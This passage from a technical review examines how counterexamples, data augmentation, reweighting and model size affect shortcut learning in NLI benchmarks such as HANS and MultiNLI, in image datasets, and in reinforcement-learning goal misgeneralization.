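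Deleting counterexamples also both leaves fewer examples to learn from and makes the shortcut more reliable. By McCoy and colleagues' count, the overlap rule is right for about 89% of the MultiNLI pairs to which it applies. After Tu and colleagues' deletions, it is right for all of them. Their random control does not test the effect of this increase in reliability, because deleting 6.4% of the data at random removes supporting pairs and counterexamples in proportion and leaves the rule about as reliable as before.

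Removing the counterexamples could close the gap between the larger and smaller models even if the larger model learns no more from them than the smaller one does. The larger model might instead have a better grasp of grammar from pretraining, which could be enough for it to avoid the shortcut on many HANS pairs while the training data contain some evidence against the shortcut. Once every high-overlap pair in the training data is entailment, both models could learn to predict entailment for all such pairs, and the gap would disappear.

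Scoring by accuracy adds to the problem, because two models that always predict entailment both get 50% on HANS even if one is much closer to giving up the shortcut.

A better experiment would vary both the size of the model and the number of counterexamples. Let A(s, k) be the robust accuracy of a model of size s after fine-tuning with k counterexamples. The gap between sizes is then

G(k) = A(large, k) − A(small, k)

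If larger models avoid shortcuts by learning from the counterexamples, G(0) should be close to zero, and most of the gap should appear as k rises towards the full 727. If their advantage is already in the pretrained model, G(0) should be about as large as G(727).

The design would also have to keep the shortcut equally reliable throughout, by deleting supporting pairs in proportion to the counterexamples. At k = 0, this means deleting every full-overlap pair, whatever its label, so that the training data contain no direct evidence either way. This would remove little data, since McCoy and colleagues found about 2,400 pairs that support or contradict the heuristics, or 0.6% of the training set. A second set of runs could delete only the counterexamples, to show how much the reliability of the shortcut matters. Measuring the probability that a model assigns to entailment, as well as its accuracy,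 would reveal differences between models that both score 50%.

Detecting a partial effect of removing the counterexamples would take many runs. In Tu and colleagues' results, BERT-large beat BERT-base by 8.9 points on HANS, with standard deviations across seeds of 0.6 points for BERT-large and 3.4 for BERT-base. If the spread stayed the same after the removal, five runs per condition would give the change in the gap a standard error of about 2.2 points. Five runs would therefore be enough to detect the gap disappearing, but barely enough to detect it shrinking by half.

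Ghosal and Li came closest to this design, though with images. They cut the whole Waterbirds training set to a quarter and then to a tenth of its size, which kept the proportions of the four groups nearly constant. They meant to study small datasets, but their experiment also tests how model size and the number of counterexamples affect accuracy when the shortcut stays about equally reliable. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for the smallest and largest models of two families, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k.

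| Training images | Waterbirds on land | DeiT-III, small | DeiT-III, base | Gap | BiT, smallest | BiT, largest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,795 | 56 | 76.2 | 82.5 | 6.3 | 75.1 | 80.5 | 5.4 |
| 1,199 | 13 | 63.7 | 71.7 | 8.0 | 63.1 | 62.1 | −1.0 |
| 480 | 5 | 54.9 | 60.6 | 5.7 | 49.3 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

The gap between the DeiT-III models stays at six to eight points whether there are 56 counterexamples or five, as expected if the advantage came from pretraining. Most of the gap between the BiT models disappears with fewer counterexamples, as expected if the larger model's advantage came from learning from them. Both results are tentative because five counterexamples remained and the smaller sets also had fewer images of every other kind, so the models had less data to learn the task from. In the two reduced sets, the small DeiT-III had higher average accuracy than the large one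 (90.1% against 87.6% with a quarter of the data), so the larger model depended less on the background but was not better overall.

In language, nobody seems to have run the full design. Tu and colleagues tested models of several sizes, but their deletions made the shortcut more reliable and drove most of the models to 50%. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared base and large versions of three model families but left the counterexamples in place. They argue that the larger models' advantage comes from pretraining, but their evidence is how well pretrained models predict improbable sentences, not a test with the counterexamples removed.

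Another partial attempt used much larger models. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Meta's Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples were spurious. On one instruction-following task, the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The largest model led the smallest by 5.0 points with 10% spurious examples (42.4% against 37.4%) and by 2.4 points with 90% (38.2% against 35.8%).

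The counterexample explanation predicts that the larger models' lead will shrink, but the ranking of the models at 90% depended on the training method. When the researchers trained on example answers instead, the smallest model scored 33.8% and the largest 31.4%. Even at 90%, a tenth of the data lacks the spurious pattern. That is about fifty times the share of counterexamples in MultiNLI, so this setting does not test what happens when counterexamples are nearly absent.

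## Does adding new counterexamples make models robust?

Researchers can add new counterexamples instead of removing existing ones. They can choose how many to add and of what kind, then test what the model learns from them.

McCoy and colleagues tested this when they introduced HANS. They generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's thirty templates, excluding any pair already in HANS, and added them to MultiNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT-base fine-tuned on the mixture scored 100% on both the entailment and the non-entailment pairs for every heuristic. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs was 84.4%, compared with 84.1% without the added pairs. ESIM, an older network without BERT-style pretraining, also scored 99% or 100% on every part of HANS.

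Half of the added pairs are counterexamples, about twenty times as many as Tu and colleagues counted in MultiNLI. The added pairs also come from the same templates as the test, so a model could score 100% by learning thirty sentence patterns and the label for each.

### Transfer to other sentences

To check for this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. In each, they left six of the thirty templates out of the added data and tested the model on those six.

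On the fifteen non-entailment templates, BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% with no added data to 56% when the added data covered only the other templates. It scored above 80% on seven of the fifteen and below 20% on five. On the entailment templates, its average fell from 98% to 73%. Across all thirty templates, BERT improved from 55% to 64%, and ESIM from 50% to 53%. Both networks could fit the added pairs perfectly, but BERT generalized better to new templates, which is consistent with pretraining helping a model generalize from counterexamples. However, these figures appear to come from single runs, and HANS scores vary a lot by chance.

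Adding counterexamples that all have the same label may teach a model a new shortcut. In one experiment, the only added passive sentences were in entailment pairs, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors". BERT then got none of the non-entailed passives right. In another, the only added passives were in non-entailment pairs, and BERT got none of the entailed passives right, although it had labelled all of them correctly before. It had apparently learned to predict the label from the passive construction.

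McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another research group's lexical-overlap pairs, which use comparisons such as "the cat is not more nasty than the dog". After BERT was trained with all thirty templates, its accuracy on the non-entailment pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Most HANS sentences are short, which may explain the difference.

### A gap in the data or a weakness in the model?

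A model can fail a challenge set because its training data barely covered the pattern or because the model cannot handle it. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a way to tell which is the cause. They take a model trained on the original dataset and continue training it on a small number of examples from the challenge set. They stop when accuracy on the original development data has not improved for five passes, then test the model on both datasets.

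If the model now does well on both the original data and the counterexamples, the original training data had a gap. If neither score changes, the weakness probably lies in the model. If accuracy on the original data falls, the two datasets may conflict, for example by having different proportions of each label.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to ESIM and an even simpler network, using challenge sets made from MultiNLI pairs. One set adds "and true is true" to each hypothesis, which lowers its word overlap with the premise without changing the label. Training on 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MultiNLI, closed more than 90% of the gap between ESIM's original and challenge scores. The same happened with a set that adds "and false is not true". So a network without BERT's pretraining can learn a simple pattern, such as ignoring a fixed phrase, from very few examples. But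 further training barely helped with misspelled words, even after Liu and colleagues added a component that processes words letter by letter.

Closing the gap doesn't prove that a model has learned the intended skill. ESIM also needed only 100 examples to close the gap on a numerical reasoning set, but its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI pairs fell substantially. About 35% of the hypotheses in that set contain "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those are neutral. A program with three rules based on patterns like this scores above 80% without doing any arithmetic. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) found a similar drop with RoBERTa-large on inference from tables. Training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved its performance on altered test examples but reduced it on the original test sets.

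Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, asked whether BERT fails on HANS because it lacks knowledge of syntax (the Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis) or because it does not apply that knowledge to inference (the Missed Connection Hypothesis). If BERT lacks the knowledge, it should need many examples of each construction. If it has the knowledge but does not apply it, a few examples of one construction should improve its accuracy on many others.

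Min and colleagues' most effective method swaps the subject and object of a sentence from MultiNLI. For example, it pairs the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labels the pair neutral. The method produces some odd sentences ("A lot of noise made the carriage") and some wrong labels, since "The buyer met the seller" does suggest that the seller met the buyer. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to MultiNLI and fine-tuned BERT-base 15 times with each number. The table compares the average accuracy of these runs, in percent, with that of 100 earlier runs without added pairs.

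| Test pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, non-entailment | 28 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| Lexical overlap, entailment | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Subsequence, entailment | 99 | 99 | 84 | 85 |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| Constituent, entailment | 99 | 98 | 97 | 97 |
| All of HANS | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
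| MultiNLI | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

With 405 added pairs, about 0.1% of the training data, BERT's accuracy on HANS pairs with a swapped subject and object rose from 19% to 100%. Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs do not contain. With 1,215 added pairs, it rose from 33% to 83% on non-entailment pairs with a relative clause and from 41% to 89% on those with a prepositional phrase. This supports the Missed Connection Hypothesis for these constructions. Accuracy on non-entailed passives rose only from 1% to 13%, and Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may lack the knowledge it needs for those.

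The transfer is weaker than the non-entailment scores suggest, because BERT also became less likely to predict entailment when it was correct. Averaged over the two labels, accuracy rose from 62% to 75% on the lexical overlap pairs, but by two points or less on the subsequence and constituent pairs. A general shift towards predicting "neutral" would produce the same pattern of higher non-entailment scores and lower entailment scores.

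The kind of pair matters as well as the number. Min and colleagues also made pairs by keeping the original MultiNLI premise and swapping the subject and object of its hypothesis. Few of these pairs have full overlap, because few MultiNLI entailment pairs do. With 1,215 of them, BERT scored 44% on the non-entailment lexical-overlap pairs, compared with 73% for the version with full overlap. The swapped pairs don't drop a negation, as many of MultiNLI's own counterexamples do, so a model can't use that cue to fit them while keeping the shortcut.

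### How many counterexamples does a pattern need?

Tu and colleagues measured how quickly pretrained models learn from HANS or PAWS alone by fine-tuning them on increasing numbers of examples, up to 11,990 from each dataset. Every model soon reached 100% accuracy on HANS. Accuracy rose slowly on the Quora part of PAWS, and the models struggled to reach about 90% with all 11,990 examples.

PAWS sentences are harder than HANS sentences. They average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2, and their grammatical structure is more deeply nested. Within PAWS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were less accurate on the longer and more nested pairs. But HANS is easy to learn partly because its test pairs come from the same thirty templates as its training pairs, so the difference between the two curves reflects more than the difficulty of the underlying skills. Still, the curves make it unsurprising that the models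 learned so little from the 247 counterexamples in Quora Question Pairs.

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020) ran a more controlled study of the same question in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* They trained small networks without pretraining to label sequences of ten numbers as 1 or 0. The shortcut was to check whether the sequence contained the number 2. The intended rule was one of four, ranging from "contains a 1" to "contains the same number twice in a row". They measured each rule's difficulty by the number of bits needed to encode the labels with a trained network's help, which ranged from about 280 for the easiest rule to about 250,000 for the hardest.

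The basic training set had 200,000 sequences. The shortcut and the intended rule both gave the label 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 sequences that contained a 2 but broke the intended rule, and up to 100,000 that followed the rule without containing a 2.

For the easiest rule, one sequence with a misleading 2 for every 10,000 supporting sequences was enough, but for the hardest, even equal numbers of the two were not. The network stopped relying on the 2 but usually did not learn the intended rule unless the training data also had many sequences that followed the rule without a 2. Small additions, up to about 2,000 sequences or 1% of the data, often raised accuracy on one kind of test sequence and lowered it on another. The network seemed to have switched to a different rule about the number 2.

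Min and colleagues' results look like a milder version of this, since BERT improved on the non-entailment pairs and got worse on the entailment pairs. But that improvement came from far less than 1% of the data. Jha and colleagues say that their results may not hold for large pretrained models, and that they can't tell whether the relevant threshold is 2,000 examples or 1%.

MultiNLI also differs from their set-up in having plenty of entailment pairs without full overlap, which the overlap rule does not cover.

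### Training on several tasks at once

Adding counterexamples requires knowing the shortcut in advance. Tu and colleagues tried a more general alternative, multi-task learning, in which one model trains on several related datasets together, with a shared network and a separate output layer for each dataset. To improve paraphrase detection on Quora Question Pairs, they added MultiNLI, SNLI and HANS.

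BERT-base's score on the Quora part of PAWS rose from 36.1% to 45.9%, and RoBERTa-base's from 42.6% to 51.7%. Accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed at about 91%. Tu and colleagues left out different sets of pairs, including the 228 Quora counterexamples from the previous section, to find out where BERT-base's gain came from.

| Training of BERT-base | PAWS, Quora part (%) |
|---|---|
| Quora pairs only | 36.1 |
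| All four datasets | 45.9 |
| Without 228 Quora counterexamples | 38.2 |
| Without 228 random Quora pairs | 44.3 |
| Without 727 MultiNLI counterexamples | 44.3 |
| Without 727 random MultiNLI pairs | 45.0 |

Removing the 228 Quora counterexamples eliminated most of the gain, while removing the MultiNLI counterexamples did little harm. Leaving out HANS lowered the score by only 0.6 points. Tu and colleagues conclude that the extra datasets help the model learn from the counterexamples already in the Quora data, rather than directly teaching it to avoid the shortcut.

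The number 228 doesn't match the 247 counterexamples counted elsewhere in the paper. The 247 are non-paraphrases whose two questions have the same words, counting repetitions, and the 228 are non-paraphrases with 100% overlap. Any pair with the same words should also have 100% overlap, so the second count should be at least as large as the first. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If the 228 are a subset of the 247, then 19 counterexamples remained in the training data, which might partly explain why 38.2% is still two points above 36.1%.

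Always answering "not a paraphrase" scores 69%, so a model can reach 45.9% without using word order. The result therefore shows that the counterexamples changed the model's answers, but not that the model learned to use word order.

On HANS, multi-task learning raised BERT-base's accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%. Almost all of the gain came from the lexical overlap pairs, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.5%, while accuracy on the subsequence pairs went from 52.7% to 53.1%. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large did not improve on HANS. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa already generalizes well enough from MultiNLI's counterexamples, which would fit the counterexample explanation. But RoBERTa may instead have had nothing to learn about inference from these auxiliary datasets.

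### Counterexamples written by language models

Templates and word swaps produce a narrow range of sentences, but a language model can now write more varied counterexamples cheaply. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used this approach against a shortcut based on phrases in the hypothesis. In SNLI, for instance, every hypothesis containing "nobody is" contradicts its premise. A model that saw only the hypotheses got 61.6% of the pairs right, almost twice the 33.3% expected from guessing.

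The method first scores each two-word phrase w for each label l:

score(w, l) = log count(w, l) × log( P(l | w) / P(l) )

Here count(w, l) is how often the phrase occurs with the label, P(l | w) is the share of the phrase's occurrences that have the label, and P(l) is the label's overall share. The score is high when a phrase is both common and a strong clue to the label. "Nobody is" occurs 1,784 times, always with the label contradiction, and scores about 8. "In the" is almost twenty times as common but tells a reader almost nothing about the label, so it scores between 2 and 3.

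For pairs containing any of the twenty highest-scoring phrases for each label, a language model changed the premise as little as possible to change the correct label. The hypothesis stayed the same, so the phrase in it no longer predicted the label. Two language models then checked each new pair, and Román Jaimes kept only those that both accepted, leaving 14,631 new pairs to go with the 14,631 originals.

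Román Jaimes further fine-tuned ELECTRA-Small, a small model already trained on SNLI, in two ways. Training only on the 29,262 original and rewritten pairs lowered its accuracy on ordinary SNLI pairs from 89.4% to 84.1%. The second method, dynamic balanced sampling, adds an equal number of random SNLI pairs and draws new ones for each of the three training passes. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was 88.4% with this method.

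Both methods raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%. Consistency is the share of cases in which the model labels both the original pair and its rewritten version correctly. A model that uses only the hypothesis scores zero, because the hypothesis stays the same while the label changes. The balanced mixture achieved the same gain in consistency while avoiding most of the loss in ordinary accuracy.

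The test has only 468 originals and their 468 rewritten versions, which came from the same procedure as the training pairs and target the same kinds of phrases. Román Jaimes did not test the model on HANS or on any other shortcut, so these results don't show whether the effect of training transfers to other shortcuts.

### Moving the coin in reinforcement learning

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The researchers trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the agent for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully,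 but it had learned to move right instead of to get the coin.

When 2% of the training levels were counterexamples, with the coin placed at random, the agents missed the coin much less often at test time, and a larger share of counterexamples helped more. Two percent is about ten times the share of counterexamples in MultiNLI.

The position of the counterexamples matters too. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the goal was cheese, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese over quite a large region around the upper right corner before the agent stopped relying on the corner. As with HANS and PAWS, the amount of variety needed differs from task to task.

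In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare counterexamples may not be enough and propose a way to make more of them. They call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly and still do badly on the right one. Suppose a share α of the training levels is distinguishing and the total reward per level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most α on average. If training only gets within a small ε of the best possible average reward, it can produce such an agent when α is no larger than ε. The same reasoning applies to a model that ignores the 0.19% of MultiNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule.

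Their remedy replaces average reward with regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

V(π, θ) is the expected reward of agent π on level θ, and the maximum is over all agents π′. Training aims to minimize regret on whichever mix of levels makes it largest. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret when the cheese is away from the corner, so those levels come to dominate training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the optimum on this objective is also within ε of the best possible reward on any mix of the available levels.

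The training programs store and replay levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. One version also edits the stored levels to make similar ones. In two of the three maze games, ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method worked at 1%. The strongest method edited levels and used the exact value of the best possible reward. It worked in all three games at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

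The best possible reward is rarely known exactly outside such games. Without it, the programs estimate regret from the agent's best result so far on a level. In the most complex game, where the agent collects keys to open chests, it seldom did well by chance on distinguishing levels, so the estimates were misleading. In that game, the editing version did worse than ordinary training.

Replay also cannot help when the training data contain no distinguishing levels. Editing levels can help if the edits create distinguishing ones, for instance by moving the cheese out of the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that editing kept the agent from learning the wrong goal even when α was zero. Editing still requires a correct reward in the new levels, just as a swapped sentence pair helps only if its label is right.

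## Does repeating the existing counterexamples help, and does size change the answer?

Researchers can make existing counterexamples count for more, without adding new ones, by showing them more often or by multiplying their loss (the number that training tries to reduce). In some experiments, this helped small models but failed for larger ones. In others, larger pretrained models did better on the rare examples without any repetition.

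### Groups and weights

Most of this research sorts training examples into groups by label and shortcut feature, and reports worst-group accuracy. On MultiNLI, the usual feature is not word overlap but a negation word in the hypothesis, such as "no" or "never". LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, give these counts for a split of the corpus with 206,175 training pairs:

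| Label | Pairs with a negation word | Pairs without |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 11,158 | 57,498 |
| Entailment | 1,521 | 67,376 |
| Neutral | 1,992 | 66,630 |

About 76% of the hypotheses with a negation word contradict their premise, so the shortcut is to predict contradiction whenever such a word appears. The other 3,513 pairs with a negation word are counterexamples, and they make up 1.7% of the data. That is about nine times the share of word-overlap counterexamples that Tu and colleagues counted, so a method that works on negation counterexamples may still fail on word overlap.

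Ordinary training, also known as empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over all n training examples:

R(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here w stands for the model's weights and ℓ for its loss on example i, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ. A small group barely affects this average. The weighted objective divides each loss by p(gᵢ), the share of the training data that belongs to the example's group:

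R_weighted(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ) / p(gᵢ)

Every group then has the same total influence. On Waterbirds, one picture of a waterbird on land counts as much as 62 pictures of landbirds on land.

Upweighting applies this formula directly. Upsampling keeps the ordinary loss but draws each example by picking a group at random, with equal probability, and then an example from that group. Subsetting cuts every group to the size of the smallest, which on Waterbirds leaves 224 of 4,795 images. Papers use these names inconsistently, and some call upsampling "reweighting".

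Upweighting and upsampling agree on average. An, Ying and Zhu (2020), in *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, show why they can still behave differently. Suppose group i makes up a share fᵢ of the data and should have a share aᵢ of the influence. Let Gᵢ be the gradient from one of its examples, which sets the direction and size of the update to the model. Upweighting draws the group with probability fᵢ and multiplies the gradient by aᵢ/fᵢ. Upsampling draws it with probability aᵢ and leaves the gradient alone. The average gradient is the same, but the average squared gradient is not:

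| | Average gradient | Average squared gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Upweighting | Σ fᵢ (aᵢ/fᵢ) Gᵢ = Σ aᵢGᵢ | Σ (aᵢ²/fᵢ) Gᵢ² |
| Upsampling | Σ aᵢGᵢ | Σ aᵢGᵢ² |

A rare group's term in the last column is aᵢ/fᵢ times larger with upweighting than with upsampling. For MultiNLI's entailment pairs with a negation word, that factor is about 23 if all six groups have equal influence. With upweighting, roughly four in five batches of 32 pairs contain no such pair, and the update is very large when one appears. With upsampling, every batch contains about five.

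An and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that has a single parameter, θ. A rare group makes up 10% of the data but should have 60% of the influence. Its loss is lowest at θ = 1 and flat below zero, while the common group's loss is lowest at θ = −1 and flat above zero, so the best overall value is 1. With upweighting and a learning rate of 0.5, each rare example moves θ past 1 to a point twice as far away on the other side. Starting from 1.1, five rare examples take θ to 0.8, 1.4, 0.2, 2.6 and −2.2. The rare group's loss is flat there, so its examples no longer have any effect, and θ settles at −1. With upsampling at the same learning rate, each rare example halves θ's distance from 1, and θ settles at 1. A lower learning rate reduces the overshooting, but in another of their examples upweighting still ended at the wrong value with a rate of 0.12.

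### When larger models do worse on the rare group

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained models of increasing size with the weighted objective on two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA. CelebA contains celebrity photographs, and the task is to tell blond hair from other hair. Gender is the shortcut feature because blond men make up only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

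For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and widened its layers by a factor of up to 96. For Waterbirds, they used a fixed pretrained network to turn each image into a list of numbers. They multiplied the list by a random matrix, set negative results to zero, and trained a linear classifier on the output, varying the number of these random features from 1 to 10,000. More random features make the training images easier to fit but do not improve the information the pretrained network extracts from them.

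An overparameterized model has more parameters than it needs to label every training example correctly. The table gives the percent error on the worst group.

| Dataset and model | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4 | 25.6 |
| CelebA, overparameterized networks | 0 | over 60 |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7 | 26.6 |
| Waterbirds, overparameterized models | 0 | 42.4 at best |

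Average test error improved with size on both datasets, so a researcher looking only at the average would have chosen the largest models. Without upweighting, worst-group error was high at every size. Upweighting helped the small models, but its benefit shrank or disappeared as they grew.

### Why a model might memorize the exceptions

The overparameterized models correctly labelled every training picture of blond men and of waterbirds on land, but had their highest test error on these groups. Sagawa and colleagues call this memorization, meaning that the models fit particular examples using patterns that do not carry over to new ones.

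A small model can't memorize many examples. When the rare group is weighted heavily, relying on the shortcut gives the model a high training loss, so it has to use the intended feature. A larger model can reach zero training loss by using the intended feature and memorizing the examples where that feature is unclear, or by using the shortcut and memorizing the counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues propose that training favours whichever solution needs less memorization.

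The test used artificial data with 3,000 examples. Each example had 100 noisy numbers that depended on the true label and 100 much less noisy numbers that depended on a shortcut feature, which matched the label in 90% of examples. The worst-group error was 28.5% for the best small model and levelled off at about 55% for the largest models.

By a rough count, models favor the shortcut here because it leaves them fewer examples to memorize. Averaging the 100 noisy numbers gives the wrong label about 16% of the time, so a model that relies on them has to memorize about 480 examples, compared with 300 counterexamples for a model that relies on the shortcut. If the shortcut matches the label only half the time, relying on it leaves 1,500 examples to memorize. When Sagawa and colleagues made that change, the larger models did better on the worst group than all the smaller ones. Increasing model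 size also stopped hurting performance when they replaced the shortcut numbers with noise.

They proved a version of the argument for linear classifiers. Each example has one intended feature, one shortcut feature and N noise features. When N is very large, the noise patterns of different examples barely overlap, so a classifier can fix its answer on one example without changing its answer on any other. Every such fix adds to the squared length of the weight vector, ‖w‖². If n is the number of training examples, n_min the number of counterexamples and σ² the size of the noise, then

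- some classifier that uses only the shortcut has ‖w‖² ≤ c₁ + c₂ n_min / σ²
- every classifier that uses only the intended feature has ‖w‖² ≥ c₃ n / σ²

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants. Among classifiers that fit all the training data with a fixed margin, training in this setting ends at the one with the smallest ‖w‖². When n_min is much smaller than n, that favours the shortcut. Weighting the examples does not help, because once a linear classifier can fit everything, the weighted and unweighted losses lead to the same final classifier.

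The theorem applies when at most one training example in 2,001 is a counterexample, there are at least 100 counterexamples, and the shortcut feature has very little noise. A large enough classifier then mislabels at least two thirds of the worst group, while a classifier without noise features, trained with the weighted loss on plenty of data, mislabels less than a quarter. Increasing the classifier's size also hurt in the simulation with 10% counterexamples, so these conditions are not necessary.

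Subsetting works where weighting fails because it removes the common examples that give the shortcut its advantage. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained an overparameterized network on 3.4% of the data and got a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best small model trained on all the data with weights had a worst-group error of 25.6% and about the same average error as the larger network.

The word-overlap shortcut differs from these cases because it applies to only about 2,400 MultiNLI pairs, by McCoy and colleagues' count. A model that uses the shortcut on these pairs must memorize 261 counterexamples, while a model that uses the sentences' meaning must memorize the pairs it would otherwise misjudge. If models misjudged these pairs as often as unseen MultiNLI pairs, that would be about 390 pairs for BERT-base and 235 for RoBERTa-large. This estimate is crude, since full-overlap pairs may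 be easier or harder than average, but it suggests how better pretraining could make the intended rule require less memorization than the shortcut, while extra capacity alone would not.

### Larger pretrained models under ordinary training

Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied how model size matters when the groups are unknown and training uses the ordinary average loss. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, starting each from both pretrained and random weights. They trained the models until they fitted all or nearly all of the training data.

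On Waterbirds and MultiNLI, larger pretrained models had lower worst-group error. On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet with 152 layers had about 18% lower worst-group error than one with 18 layers. On two CelebA tasks, size made little difference. When models started from random weights, worst-group error neither rose nor fell with size on any dataset.

This is consistent with Sagawa and colleagues, who also found that size made little difference under ordinary training without pretraining the full network. Their larger models got worse only with the weighted objective. Pham and colleagues' larger pretrained models also started with better features, whereas Sagawa and colleagues added only capacity.

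Ordinary training still left worst-group accuracy well below that of group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the loss of whichever group is doing worst. Pham and colleagues report 39.5% on Waterbirds and 67.5% on MultiNLI with ordinary training, compared with 84.6% and 77.7% from earlier work with group DRO.

The gain on MultiNLI may also come mostly from better general skill, since a larger BERT labels more pairs of every kind correctly, including entailment pairs with a negation word. But the miniature BERTs that Pham and colleagues used did not improve with size on HANS. Another reason size helps with the negation shortcut but not the overlap shortcut could be that the negation shortcut has several times as many counterexamples.

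### Balancing and long training

LaBonte and colleagues examined how model size interacts with balancing. They balanced the labels instead of the groups, because labels are always available. On CelebA, this means using equal numbers of training examples of blond and non-blond people. It also raises the share of male training examples that show blond men from 2% to about 11%, without needing gender labels.

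Upsampling and upweighting at first raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and on CivilComments, a set of online comments to be labeled toxic or not. As training continued, it collapsed and ended no better than without balancing. With subsetting, accuracy did not collapse on either dataset. Subsetting gives the groups the same proportions as upsampling, so the proportions can't explain the difference. LaBonte and colleagues attribute the collapse to overfitting, because training on CelebA repeats the same 1,387 blond men many times. They trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual, and stopping early appears to avoid the problem.

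Subsetting can discard rare counterexamples. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so balancing the labels this way removes more than two thirds of the landbirds. Only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water remain, and worst-group accuracy falls.

To avoid both problems, LaBonte and colleagues discard only part of the larger class and upsample the smaller one to match. On Waterbirds, this reached 81.1% with two landbirds left for every waterbird, compared with 79.9% for upsampling alone. It was also the best method on CivilComments, but subsetting was better on CelebA.

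They then fine-tuned pretrained models of increasing size, from 3.4 million to 88 million parameters for images and from 4.4 million to 109 million for text. Worst-group accuracy generally rose with size when they used the best balancing method for each dataset. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, it stayed flat or fell, most severely on CivilComments. *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a master's thesis at Georgia Tech, gives some of the figures. On Waterbirds, the mixed method's accuracy rose from 69.2% for the smallest model to 81.1% for the largest. Scaling up without balancing could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10%.

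MultiNLI needed no such balancing because its three labels are already about equally common. Larger BERTs did better on its worst group, and no BERT fitted all of the training data. Across datasets, increasing model size gained as much as 40 points for models that could not fit all the training data and as much as 12 for those that could. This is the pattern to expect if the memorization argument is right, though the datasets differ in other ways too.

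### Balancing the groups of MultiNLI

MultiNLI's labels are balanced, but its groups are not: it has 44 entailment pairs without a negation word for every one with a negation word. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, balanced the groups directly while fine-tuning BERT-base. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training with upweighting, but not with upsampling or subsetting. Zhang's thesis reports the same result, but it is not an independent replication because Zhang worked on both papers.

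Hill and colleagues suggest that upweighting puts too much weight on noisy examples from the small groups. But upsampling gives the same examples just as much weight by repeating them. Over 20 passes through the data, it would show BERT each entailment pair with a negation word about 450 times. The larger and less regular updates that An and colleagues describe may therefore explain the difference better, although their analysis covers a much simpler training algorithm than BERT's.

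Equal groups may not be the right target. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of small groups to large ones while keeping the total amount of data fixed, and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1:1. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method that learns a weight for each example from a small set with group labels. It had the best worst-group accuracy of the methods compared in the paper on MultiNLI and CivilComments. Hill and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the best mixture for MultiNLI gives the large groups more than an equal share.

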